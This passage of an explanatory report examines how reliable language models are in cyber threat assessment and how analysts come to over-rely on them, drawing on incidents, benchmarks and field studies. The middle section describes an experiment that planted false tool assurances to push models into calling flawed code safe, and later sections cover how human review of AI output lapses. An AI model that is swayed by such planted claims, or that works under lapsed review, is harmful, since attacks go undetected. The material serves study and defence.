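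Investigators later found two main failures, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and its computer systems did not share information with each other. However, the senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab, Iran, apparently the same strike.

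These accounts may be compatible. A targeting system can repeat an outdated entry that people failed to correct. The model would not have invented anything, but relying on it may still have been a mistake. To determine what went wrong, an investigator needs to know what data the system had, what it produced and what people did next. None of this is public in enough detail for the strike, and only part of it is public for the ship.

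### A football match that never took place

The evidence is much better in a case from England, because the official in charge admitted the error to Parliament. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which brings together the council, the police and other services, decided to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from its match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, who considered the match high risk and supplied an intelligence report on Maccabi's supporters.

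The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place. When the Home Affairs Committee of the House of Commons asked about this in early January 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, said that his force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. Days later he corrected himself in a letter to the committee, saying he had since learned that the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that many organisations have alongside their office software.

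Guildford's letter is strong evidence that Copilot produced the false match, because he was a named official making an embarrassing correction to his own testimony. The letter does not show that Copilot caused the ban. The police had other grounds, chiefly the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force described Maccabi supporters there as the main aggressors and cited information from Dutch police, who disputed important parts of that account.

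Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's work for the home secretary that January and found that confirmation bias had shaped it. The police had looked for information that favoured keeping the supporters out, and had overstated the threat they posed while understating the threat to them. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies in the police report. Without it, the police would still have had the disputed account of Amsterdam and a preference for a ban. Guildford announced his retirement within days of the review.

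The model's contribution was small, and it got through because the people involved were not looking for reasons to doubt their case. That could happen just as easily in a cyber investigation. An analyst who already suspects a particular group may ask a model for that group's earlier attacks, receive one that never happened, and copy it into a report because it fits. When Guildford first answered the committee, he had ultimate responsibility for the report but did not know that AI had contributed to it.

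The football error was easier to check than a false claim about a cyber attack would be. Football clubs publish their results, so anyone could have found the mistake in a minute. An analyst can also look up a supposed earlier cyber attack, but much of the evidence about attackers is private, and a failed search doesn't show that the attack never happened. There is also less time to check, since the police had weeks to prepare their report and a team dealing with a suspected intrusion may have an hour.

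### Invented flaws in curl

Phones, cars and many other devices contain curl, so a flaw in it can affect almost everyone. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found genuine security flaws. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published many of the reports it received, along with his team's replies. Unlike the ship and police cases, these reports provide a long run of claims that experts tested against the code.

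One early example, from October 2023, closely resembles a false threat warning. The project was about to release the fix for a serious flaw whose details it had kept secret when someone reported that the details had already leaked onto the internet. A real leak would have given attackers a head start, but there had been none. The reporter had relied on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had mixed facts about old flaws with invented details.

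That December, another report claimed that curl had a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it. Stenberg asked for details and received polite, fluent answers that made less and less sense. He concluded that the overflow did not exist and closed the report the same day. He later wrote that such reports take longer to dismiss than plainly bad ones because they look plausible.

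In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. Three or four members of the project's small security team usually spent half an hour to a few hours each on a submission. When the project decided in January 2026 to end the bounty, he explained that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from above 15 per cent in earlier years to below 5 per cent in 2025.

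When 15 per cent of reports are valid, the team reads about seven to find one real vulnerability, compared with 20 when only 5 per cent are valid. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the work needed to find one real vulnerability rises from about 20 hours to 60.

But obvious AI slop can't account for the whole decline. If a fifth of the reports were slop, excluding them all would have raised a success rate of 5 per cent only to about 6. Either many other reports also came from models and nobody could tell, or people were writing more bad reports themselves. Stenberg said he ended the payments to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

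AI has also worked well for the same project. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults he had found with AI-based tools. The team fixed about 50 of them, although most were ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. By April 2026, Stenberg said that the AI slop had declined, but the project was receiving so many security reports, many of them very good, that he spent hours on them every day. The low success rate of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do when a competent person checks their work.

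These reports claim that software has a weakness, not that someone is attacking it, so they are not threat assessments in the usual sense. The people who sent them often hoped for money and lost little by being wrong, unlike an analyst protecting her employer. It was also the senders who relied too much on AI, while curl's maintainers caught the mistakes because they know the code and can test it. A security operations centre also receives many plausible claims, but usually has less complete evidence to test them against.

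### Why mistaken attributions might stay unpublished

The simplest explanation for why no false attribution has been traced to generative AI is that the technology has caused few. Analysts may seldom leave attribution to a model, just as those at eSentire seldom asked GPT-4 for a verdict. Experienced analysts may also correct a model's bad guess before it reaches a report. Some practitioners tell researchers that AI has misled them, but interviews rarely include enough detail to reconstruct the incidents.

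A serious mistake could also stay hidden. A finished report may not show that a model helped write it, and both the chief constable and the officers preparing to board the ship learned late that one had. Intelligence agencies classify their assessments. A company that blamed the wrong group has little to gain from telling its customers and might be sued if it did. Rules on reporting cyber incidents generally require an account of what the attackers did, but not of which tools the defenders used to work it out.

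Attribution is also difficult because the right answer may never be known. In the Polish case, skilled investigators who had examined much of the same evidence named different groups. If one of them had relied on a faulty answer from a language model, the result would have looked like another honest disagreement. The false football match was discovered because anyone could check the fixtures, and the invented flaws in curl because the maintainers could read the code. A wrong attribution might go uncorrected for years because no similar check was available.

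The senators have asked the inspectors general to look for significant failures that the government has not disclosed, and to publish more of their findings. But the request covers AI-enabled targeting, so a mistaken cyber attribution would probably fall outside it.

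## How reliable are language models at assessing cyber threats?

Language models are fairly good at finding facts stated in a threat report and at judging an alert when given the relevant records. They do much worse when they have to find the records themselves, and they tend to accept other software's reports that nothing is wrong. How well they attribute attacks is largely unknown, because most tests measure whether a model's answers match what experts have already published.

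### Extracting facts from threat reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports about 86 hacking groups. Earlier studies had found high accuracy on single sentences or short paragraphs. The reports in this test averaged 3,009 words, and a report about one group often mentions other groups and the methods they used elsewhere. Each model had to extract the group's name, the campaign (the group plus the campaign's start date), the software vulnerabilities the attackers exploited, and how they got in.

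The researchers compared the answers with a dataset that people had checked by hand. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model finds. Suppose a report names four vulnerabilities and the model lists five, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. In this example it is 0.67.

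Without worked examples or extra training, the three models scored as follows:

| Fact to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| How the attackers got in | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

The models named the right group almost nine times in ten, but nearly half of the entry methods that GPT-4o listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues conclude that models are not ready for this work. They give no scores for human analysts on the same reports, so it is hard to say how much worse the models are than a busy analyst.

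Fine-tuning, or further training on similar examples, often lowered the models' scores. GPT-4o's score for naming the group fell from 0.87 to 0.68. But Gemini's F1 for the entry method rose from 0.71 to 0.87, so the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning does not seem to help is too broad.

To measure consistency, the researchers asked the models each question ten times, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. They scored each round, resampled the ten scores many times and recorded the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages. A perfectly consistent model would have a range of zero. The range was at most 0.02 when the models extracted information from a report, and at most 0.06 when they described a group from its name and a short description.

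Mezzi and colleagues treat this as a serious inconsistency, but the ranges are small. The ranges also describe the average score, which can stay the same while the answers about individual reports change. An analyst needs to know how often asking twice about the same report produces different answers, which these ranges don't measure.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

The same study measured calibration only for GPT-4o, because the necessary data weren't available for the other two models. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to get the model's confidence in it.

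They then calculated two measures, both of which are zero for a perfect model. For expected calibration error, they grouped the answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If GPT-4o is 90 per cent confident in a group of answers and 65 per cent of them are right, the gap is 0.25. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

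GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.16 for group names, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for vulnerabilities. For group names and campaigns, the model's confidence in each answer was less useful than its overall accuracy rate. GPT-4o got 87 per cent of group names right, and assigning that figure to every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.11, where lower is better. The model's own confidence scored 0.15. For campaigns, the fixed figure would have scored 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the model's confidence.

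This matters most for automated systems that keep high-confidence answers and discard the rest. An analyst using a chat window sees phrases like "highly consistent with" rather than token probabilities, and the study did not test whether the confidence expressed in GPT-4o's wording matches its accuracy.

### From copying to interpreting

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Microsoft, based the tests in *CyberThreat-Eval* on the daily work of cyber threat intelligence analysts at a large technology company. They tested GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and two fine-tuned models.

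Between 82 and 85 per cent of the indicators of compromise that GPT-4o and o3-mini extracted were correct. In one error, a model presented a software revision number as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The models were far worse at matching an attacker's behaviour to the right entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. GPT-4o was right in 28 per cent of its matches and found 23 per cent of the techniques that experts had identified. For o3-mini the figures were 35 and 18 per cent. A model can copy an indicator such as an address straight from the report, but it often has to infer a technique from a description of what the attacker did.

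Chen and colleagues also built an assistant that checks details against outside databases and takes corrections from experts. They write that it raised precision for indicators by 26 percentage points, but the gains in their own results are about 2 to 5 points. The assistant also helped in other ways. An analyst who had read several articles on one incident learned only from the assistant that the attackers had exploited the built-in administrator account and blank password that many MikroTik devices came with.

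### Sorting articles and alerts

The models in *CyberThreat-Eval* also had to decide which of 488 articles were worth an analyst's time. Experts had accepted 99. The published rates imply that GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, accepted 273, including 98 of those 99. The team would still have 215 fewer articles to read. GPT-4o was worse at prioritising articles, and matched the experts' score on a five-level scale 57 per cent of the time.

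Results for alerts vary widely from test to test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified all 50 real attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms in one set of alerts, and GPT-5 did slightly better. These results are strong, but the sample is small, and a model that caught all 50 attacks could still miss up to about 6 per cent in the long run.

That test supplied a recording of the relevant network traffic with each alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave GPT-4.1 a harder task. They replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity, including an attack, through a system for searching security logs. The model received one alert at a time with no other evidence, and had to choose its own searches before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. The team tested five ways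 of organising this work on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The best missed 40 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70 per cent.

The model did best with the simplest method, in which it read the alert, made up to three searches and decided. The model did no better when it could search for longer or take a majority vote of three investigations. It did worse when asked to review its own answer. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

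Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. With a method that allowed up to five searches, GPT-4.1 closed 99 per cent of attack alerts when every search found nothing, but 30 per cent when at least one returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. At the water company, a search for the foreign server an hour too early would find nothing, and the model might treat that as a sign that the laptop was fine. Better searches could probably have prevented many of these mistakes, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five methods.

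GPT-4.1's 40 per cent miss rate was measured almost entirely on alerts about website scanning. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that react when a web server rejects faulty requests, which happens when an attacker scans a website for weak points. Many security teams treat such scanning as background noise. Only two alerts involved an intruder gaining greater privileges on a computer. The two web-server rules never fired on harmless activity in this sample, so escalating every alert from them would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The experiment is more useful for showing how a model investigates than for predicting how many serious intrusions it would miss.

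Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents challenge and judge each proposed decision, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. Using GPT-4.1 again, the system missed only 3 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18 per cent of all alerts to analysts. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the same system, which suggests that how the work is organised matters a great deal. But they designed the system after studying failures on these alerts, so it needs a test on a different network and a different kind of attack.

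### When other software reports that all is well

Security teams often give a model the output of another tool, and that output can be wrong. *Trusting the Tool*, from October 2026, tests how models respond to incorrect output. The models looked for flaws in computer code rather than triaging alerts, but they faced a similar choice between trusting a tool and checking it.

The researchers used pairs of functions, short sections of a program, with a security flaw in one version and the flaw repaired in the other. They gave the models notes from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, some of which they had altered. They wrote false assurances about flawed code, for example that the program checks a value before using it, and false alarms about repaired code, claiming that an existing check was missing. A model could have disproved any of these claims by reading the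 code.

DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64 per cent when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms instead raised its accuracy on repaired code from 67 to 79 per cent, because they prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found. In its answers, it disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances.

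Some models call nearly all code flawed, so accuracy alone can hide how much the tool influences them. The researchers therefore measured how far a false note moved verdicts towards its claim, compared with true notes about the same operations. They repeated the experiment on seven models not used to develop this measure. False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts on flawed code by an average of 11 percentage points. False alarms backfired, lowering the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired code by 6 points. The difference between the two effects averaged 16 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 24.

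The models seem to fail mostly because they don't check claims. When asked to verify each claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. An instruction to treat assurances as unverified initially raised detection from 64 to 82 per cent, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. A separate checking step worked better, raising deepseek-chat's detection from 54 to 66 per cent on unseen code. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

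All eleven model configurations came from Chinese companies, and the seven later models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the result may not hold for every model a security team might use. But it is consistent with how GPT-4.1 handled empty searches. In both experiments, the model stopped investigating after a sign that nothing was wrong, which in a SOC would produce errors of omission. An attacker who gets malware past an antivirus scanner might benefit again if a language model reads the scanner's "clean" result and closes the case.

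### Surface cues, conflicting sources and new threats

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, investigated why models make mistakes. They tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven specialised for security. The tasks ranged from interpreting technical evidence to attributing attacks and recommending a response.

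Some mistakes came from relying on surface cues, such as two things appearing in the same document. For example, a threat report cited one of many vulnerabilities listed in a Microsoft bulletin, and GPT-5 wrongly inferred that attackers had exploited them all in the same campaign. The general-purpose models made this kind of mistake in 20 per cent of cases.

Conflicting or outdated sources caused problems in 36 per cent of cases. After criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, a model blamed the group Silence because of the malware Truebot. Later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. People in the Vermont case made a similar mistake by relying on a matching address.

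Models also generalised poorly to threats unlike those in their training data, a problem in 34 per cent of cases. In the MOVEit case, the model underestimated how far the damage would spread because it based its assessment on ordinary ransomware attacks with a single victim. Security-specialised models had fewer problems with surface cues (12 per cent) and conflicting sources (26 per cent), but were nearly as weak on new threats (31 per cent).

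These percentages overlap because one case can involve several kinds of mistake. They are also approximate, because four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, did most of the sorting. People reviewed the cases where the models' answers conflicted or changed, which made up less than 2 per cent of the total. The results were still close to those of human annotators.

### Attribution, and why it is hard to score

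In the same study, GPT-5 linked activity to the right group 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models did worse at detecting false flags. GPT-5 had the highest F1, at 0.68, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 scored about 0.5. Meng and colleagues improved these scores by changing details that should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, and combining each model's answers across the versions. This raised GPT-5's score for false flags by 0.09.

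A language model's description of an attacker can be clear but inaccurate and poorly sourced. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, o3-mini's explanations of how an attack happened scored 4.8 out of 5 for clarity and 4.6 for accuracy. Its descriptions of the attackers also scored 4.8 for clarity, but only 3.7 for accuracy and 3.0 for citing sources. A reader who judged them by clarity alone would trust both equally. GPT-4o did the scoring, after a trial in which it agreed with human experts more than 95 per cent of the time. The paper's scores for descriptions of attackers are almost identical for o3-mini and a fine-tuned GPT-4o on all six criteria, which may be a copying error.

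Attribution tests usually treat an earlier judgment by a security company or a government as the correct answer. If 10 per cent of these judgments were wrong, a model that repeated them all would score 100 per cent, while a model that always identified the real attacker would score 90. For the Polish attack, a test based on ESET's analysis would mark "Sandworm" as correct, but one based on CERT Polska's would mark it as wrong. Neither test would give credit for answering that the evidence doesn't settle which Russian group was responsible.

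Extraction tests avoid this problem only because they measure an easier task. When Mezzi and colleagues asked for the name of the group, they tested whether the model could find the name in the report. If the report named the wrong group, a model that repeated the error would be marked correct.

Famous cases may also be in the training data. Mezzi and colleagues used reports on attacks up to 2020, and they point out that the models' training data should already cover the groups involved. This makes the models' mistakes look worse, but it also means that a high score on old cases may reflect memorization. A current model could probably name Sandworm as the group behind Olympic Destroyer because that attribution appears many times in its training data, but this doesn't show that it would have detected the forged header in February 2018.

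CTIBench, an early set of tests that Alam and colleagues published in 2024, relied partly on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues object that analysts almost never attribute an attack by choosing from options A to D, and that such questions reward memorisation. Offering four suspects also implies that one of them is responsible, which investigators often don't know. A model can't earn credit on such a question for declining to name a culprit, as Cisco Talos did after the Olympic Destroyer attack.

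A fairer test would use attacks that took place after the model's training ended and give the model only the evidence that investigators had at the time. The model would assign a probability to each suspect, including "someone else", and researchers would score those probabilities once stronger evidence came out, such as a confession or intercepted messages. Such evidence comes out in few cases, so collecting enough could take years. Researchers could get answers sooner by staging attacks and planting false clues, though the deception may be easier to detect than in a real attack.

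### Which findings may have aged

| Study | Models tested | Result most likely to have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2 | Accuracy on long reports |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and 12 others | Scores on individual tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini, two fine-tuned models | Matching behaviour to techniques |
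| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-Reasoner, GPT-4o-mini | The gap between strong and weak models |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4.1 | The share of attack alerts missed |
| *Trusting the Tool* | Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, some from mid-2026 | The size of the effect for each model |

Recently published studies can rely on older models. Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026 but used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and Mezzi and colleagues tested even older models. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes when they extract facts from a long report, so the scores from 2025 are best read as a lower bound. A security team cannot use them to determine how accurate its current model is.

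The tendency to trust reassuring tools looks more durable. *Trusting the Tool* found it in six of the seven models in its second experiment. One of the six was a July 2026 version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7, whose detection rate for flaws was 14 percentage points lower when the notes falsely said the code was safe.

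## How does reliance on a model displace an analyst's judgment?

An analyst can make the final decision and still have little influence over it. If she reads the model's answer before opening the logs, she starts from its hypothesis, and if she reads its summary instead of the logs, she weighs only the evidence it includes. A persuasive explanation and a long queue both discourage her from looking further, and after months of good answers she may lose the habit of checking. Researchers have evidence for several of these steps, some of it from other professions, but the complete sequence is an inference.

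### What practitioners say

Thurner and colleagues give the fullest account from inside security operations centres (SOCs). They interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: overreliance, hallucination, bias, data leakage and model drift, in which a model's performance worsens or the model no longer suits current threats. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because interviewees feared it would lead to missed attacks.

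Most interviewees blamed overreliance on people more than on the technology. The researchers sorted their explanations into seven human factors:

| Factor | How practitioners explained it |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift towards accepting answers uncritically |
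| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less energy for critical evaluation |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | People who share a decision with an AI system feel less accountable for it |

Thurner and colleagues recorded perceptions of these effects but did not measure them. For example, they did not test whether tired analysts check less than rested ones. They acknowledge that interviewees may have overstated how carefully they check, and that showing people a list of known risks may have made those risks seem more important.

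The study also recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. But the two most striking warnings, that reviews gradually lapse and that skills fade, were expectations. The peer reviewers noted that the study counted a finding as experience-based if even one participant had experienced it, which can make a problem look more common than it is.

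### The first answer

People who begin with an estimate tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) says AI suggestions can have the same effect and cites research that found stronger anchoring when people had less time to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of people writing with help from a chatbot, in which the chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions. None of this research concerned threat assessment, but an analyst who asks a model what an alert means is in a similar position.

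Suppose the model's answer at the water company is that the scrambled command looks like a maintenance script. The analyst searches for a maintenance job, finds one scheduled for that week and closes the alert. She checked the answer only by looking for evidence that would support it. If the answer had been ransomware, she might have searched for encrypted files instead.

Some analysts begin an investigation with a model's draft. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe six months inside a multinational company's security operations center, where two researchers built language-model tools with the staff. One tool drafted reports on the root cause of an incident. A new recruit told them, "I start my investigation with this to get an approach". The draft may well have been a better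 starting point than the recruit could have found alone. It may also have narrowed the investigation, but that is an inference, because the researchers did not compare it with investigations that began without the tool.

They also report that analysts treated the tools' outputs as provisional hypotheses and judged whether the results were consistent and fitted patterns they knew. This evidence comes from one company, and the people who gathered it were evaluating tools they had built. Still, it shows that an analyst who reads a model's answer first does not have to accept it.

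A security manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues described how his team rejected a model's wrong first answer. The model kept flagging the team's nightly backups as suspected data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night match the usual signs of theft. The team recognized the mistake because it knew its own backup schedule. An analyst at an outside firm that monitors dozens of customers might not know the schedule, and would then investigate a theft that never happened.

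### The evidence she sees

The field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives the most direct evidence of how much of a model's work analysts adopt. The assistant searched several systems for records about an alert, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets in a university's security operations centre, where all of them had worked for at least six months. They reused at least some of the assistant's text in 91 per cent of their final reports. They kept its verdict in 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent, so they sometimes reused its text without accepting its judgment.

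Analysts hardly used the assistant during its first four weeks. They changed their minds after the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let analysts confirm that a result was real without repeating the search. The screenshots protect well against invented evidence, but they cannot show that the assistant failed to run a search it needed, so an analyst who checks them may not notice the omission. GPT-4.1 made this kind of omission in the replayed attack described earlier, when it closed alerts after searches that found nothing.

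The analysts sometimes went further. They added their own screenshots to 51 tickets and filled a gap in the evidence by hand on 12. They also knew things the assistant could not look up. Of the 40 alerts it marked as uncertain, they closed 26 as benign, including 15 about a service that lets people connect a private computer to the internet. Each of those 15 looked odd in isolation, but students at that university often set up such connections.

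However, the published counts imply that analysts changed 36 of the assistant's verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious. They apparently accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, because most alerts are harmless. But the researchers did not have anyone independently reinvestigate the tickets, so the data would not show a missed attack among the 38.

### Why checking comes to seem unnecessary

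The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a model's explanations help, and the experiments described earlier also had mixed results. Many interviewees wanted reasons and sources so they could verify an answer, but one engineer pointed out that the reasons can look sound even when the answer is wrong.

*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing research literature, argues that fluent answers can make people feel less need to check them. Participants who expected to save more time were also more willing to accept unverified output, though the correlation was modest, at 0.30. The correlation doesn't establish that expecting to save time made people less careful, because people who already trusted the system may have expected it to save more time.

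Checking a model's answer takes time away from other alerts. Suppose an analyst has 48 alerts to handle in an eight-hour shift, or ten minutes for each. If she spends half an hour verifying one answer, she uses up the time for two other alerts, either of which might be the real attack. So accepting an answer without a full check can be sensible, and a manager who tells her to verify everything without giving her more time has not solved the problem.

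An analyst relies too much on a model when she gives every alert the same quick look, including those where a mistake would have serious consequences or the model has little relevant information. An unexplained login to a computer that controls pumps deserves a half-hour investigation, even if the model's answer looks as convincing as its answer about a routine software update.

### How review becomes a habit

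The manager with the backup problem also described how a team might stop reviewing a model's work. People use a model in daily life, start to trust it and bring it into security operations, where it also works well. Then, he said, "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again, and eventually the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Thurner and colleagues labelled this an expectation, so he wasn't describing something that had happened in his SOC.

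Researchers have measured something similar in software development, where people review AI agents' code before it goes into use. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time while writing 28 per cent fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The study does not rule out that approvals rose because reviewers had learned that the code was good, but it argues that reviewers who had only adjusted their trust would have continued to inspect the code just as closely.

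That argument is weaker than it looks, because someone with good reason to trust an author may reasonably inspect less, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the habit in approval behaviour too, but did not find the expected decline in the language of the reviews. The approval rate followed a steady trend, which is consistent with the slow drift the manager feared.

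In a SOC, a good record on past alerts can be especially misleading. If five of every thousand alerts came from real attacks, a model that called every alert harmless would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. An analyst who checked a hundred of its answers at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding no mistakes, and she could conclude that the model was excellent even though it would miss every attack.

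Analysts can also misjudge a model's errors because false alarms are easier to notice than missed attacks. The false alarms about backups came back every night until somebody recognised them. When a model wrongly labels an intrusion harmless and the analyst closes the case, she may hear nothing more about it for months. A team reacting to the mistakes it sees could therefore adjust the model to flag less activity, and become more likely to miss attacks.

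### Who owns the decision, and who could make it alone?

A security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, her manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible if a model made a mistake. If nobody has settled this, each can assume that another is checking. The analyst might trust that the vendor tested the product, while her manager trusts that she read the logs. Practitioners said that sharing a decision with AI makes people feel less accountable, but the interviews did not measure whether they then check less. In the university SOC, analysts signed their reports and remained responsible for closing tickets, which may help explain why they overruled a third of the verdicts.

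The evidence on fading skills comes mostly from outside security. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation can remove the ordinary work that prepares operators for abnormal conditions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which airline pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. It also cites research showing that doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI fell after their clinics introduced AI assistance. Colonoscopy is closer to an analyst's work, but a before-and-after comparison cannot easily rule out other changes at the clinics as the cause.

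If the same thing happened in a SOC, an analyst might still remember how to search the logs but find it harder to decide what to search for. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that he expected skills to erode, and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" Nobody in the study reported measuring such a loss.

Newcomers face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. An engineer in the same study was pleased that juniors could ask a language model questions instead of interrupting senior staff. The juniors probably get faster answers, but they may have fewer conversations in which an experienced colleague asks how they know something. Some practitioners also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models help juniors most.

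Analysts can also learn from models. One security chief said his company used a model to train new staff and certify their skills, and that onboarding had become much faster. An analyst told Hahn and colleagues that using their tools "helps us learn more". Whether analysts gain or lose skill probably depends on whether they use a model to help them understand the evidence or use it instead of reading the evidence.

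### How a guess becomes a finding

A wrong assessment does the most damage when it reaches someone who can act on it but cannot see how the analyst arrived at it. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report on 26 of the 108 university tickets. They often had good reason to, because they knew what was normal on their network. They also softened the assistant's verdict on eight tickets, so editing did not always make reports sound more certain.

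The next reader sees only a confident sentence and cannot tell whether the analyst resolved the doubt or merely deleted it. If she condenses several tickets into a briefing for the director, "possibly the same group as last month's intrusion" can become "the same group as last month". The deletion of caveats from tickets is documented, but the claim that it misleads directors in cyber cases is an inference, although the report about the Chinese ship appears to have gained authority in much the same way.

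Hahn and colleagues built their root-cause tool partly to guard against unsupported claims. Its reports had a section for gaps in the data and assumptions, and its instructions told the model to say when information was unavailable instead of guessing. But this precaution works only if the section on gaps is kept when someone shortens the report to one page. Root-cause analysis at that company also involved lawyers and managers, who would be poorly placed to notice a missing technical detail.

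A director may also receive the same mistake in two reports. Suppose the water company's analyst asks a model who was behind the intrusion, and an outside intelligence firm asks the same model about the same evidence. Both reports name the same wrong group. Because they have different authors and wording, the director reasonably thinks that two teams reached the conclusion independently.

Suppose the analyst began with a 20 per cent probability that the group was responsible, and that a report naming the group is four times as likely if it was responsible as if it was not. One report should raise her estimate to 50 per cent, and a second, independent report should raise it to 80. If the second report contains only the model's answer to the same question, her estimate should stay at 50.

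There appears to be no documented case of a model causing false corroboration in cyber attribution, so the risk is inferred, but it is plausible. The Illinois water pump story also seemed to have several sources when everyone was relying on one log. With a model, the problem would be harder to discover, because analysts do not always record that they used one. Using two models may not remove it if both learned about the group from the same public reports.

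### The "competence shadow"

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) turns a similar account into a mathematical model for safety engineering, where engineers list the ways a machine such as a care robot could hurt someone. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that reviewers fail to consider because they began with an AI-generated analysis.

The model defines quality as the share of real hazards that somebody identifies. Let *a* be the probability that the AI finds a given hazard, and *h* the probability that an engineer working alone finds it. If the AI drafts the analysis and one engineer reviews it, the expected quality is:

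Q = a + (1 − a) × s × h

The engineer can improve the result only by finding hazards that the AI missed, and *s* is the share of her usual ability that she retains while reviewing. Siddique calculates *s* by multiplying four assumed numbers:

- The AI's categories limit which hazards she thinks of (0.8).
- She spends 70 per cent of her effort checking what the AI found, which leaves 30 per cent for looking elsewhere (0.3).
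- She discards some of her own findings because the AI did not have them (0.7).
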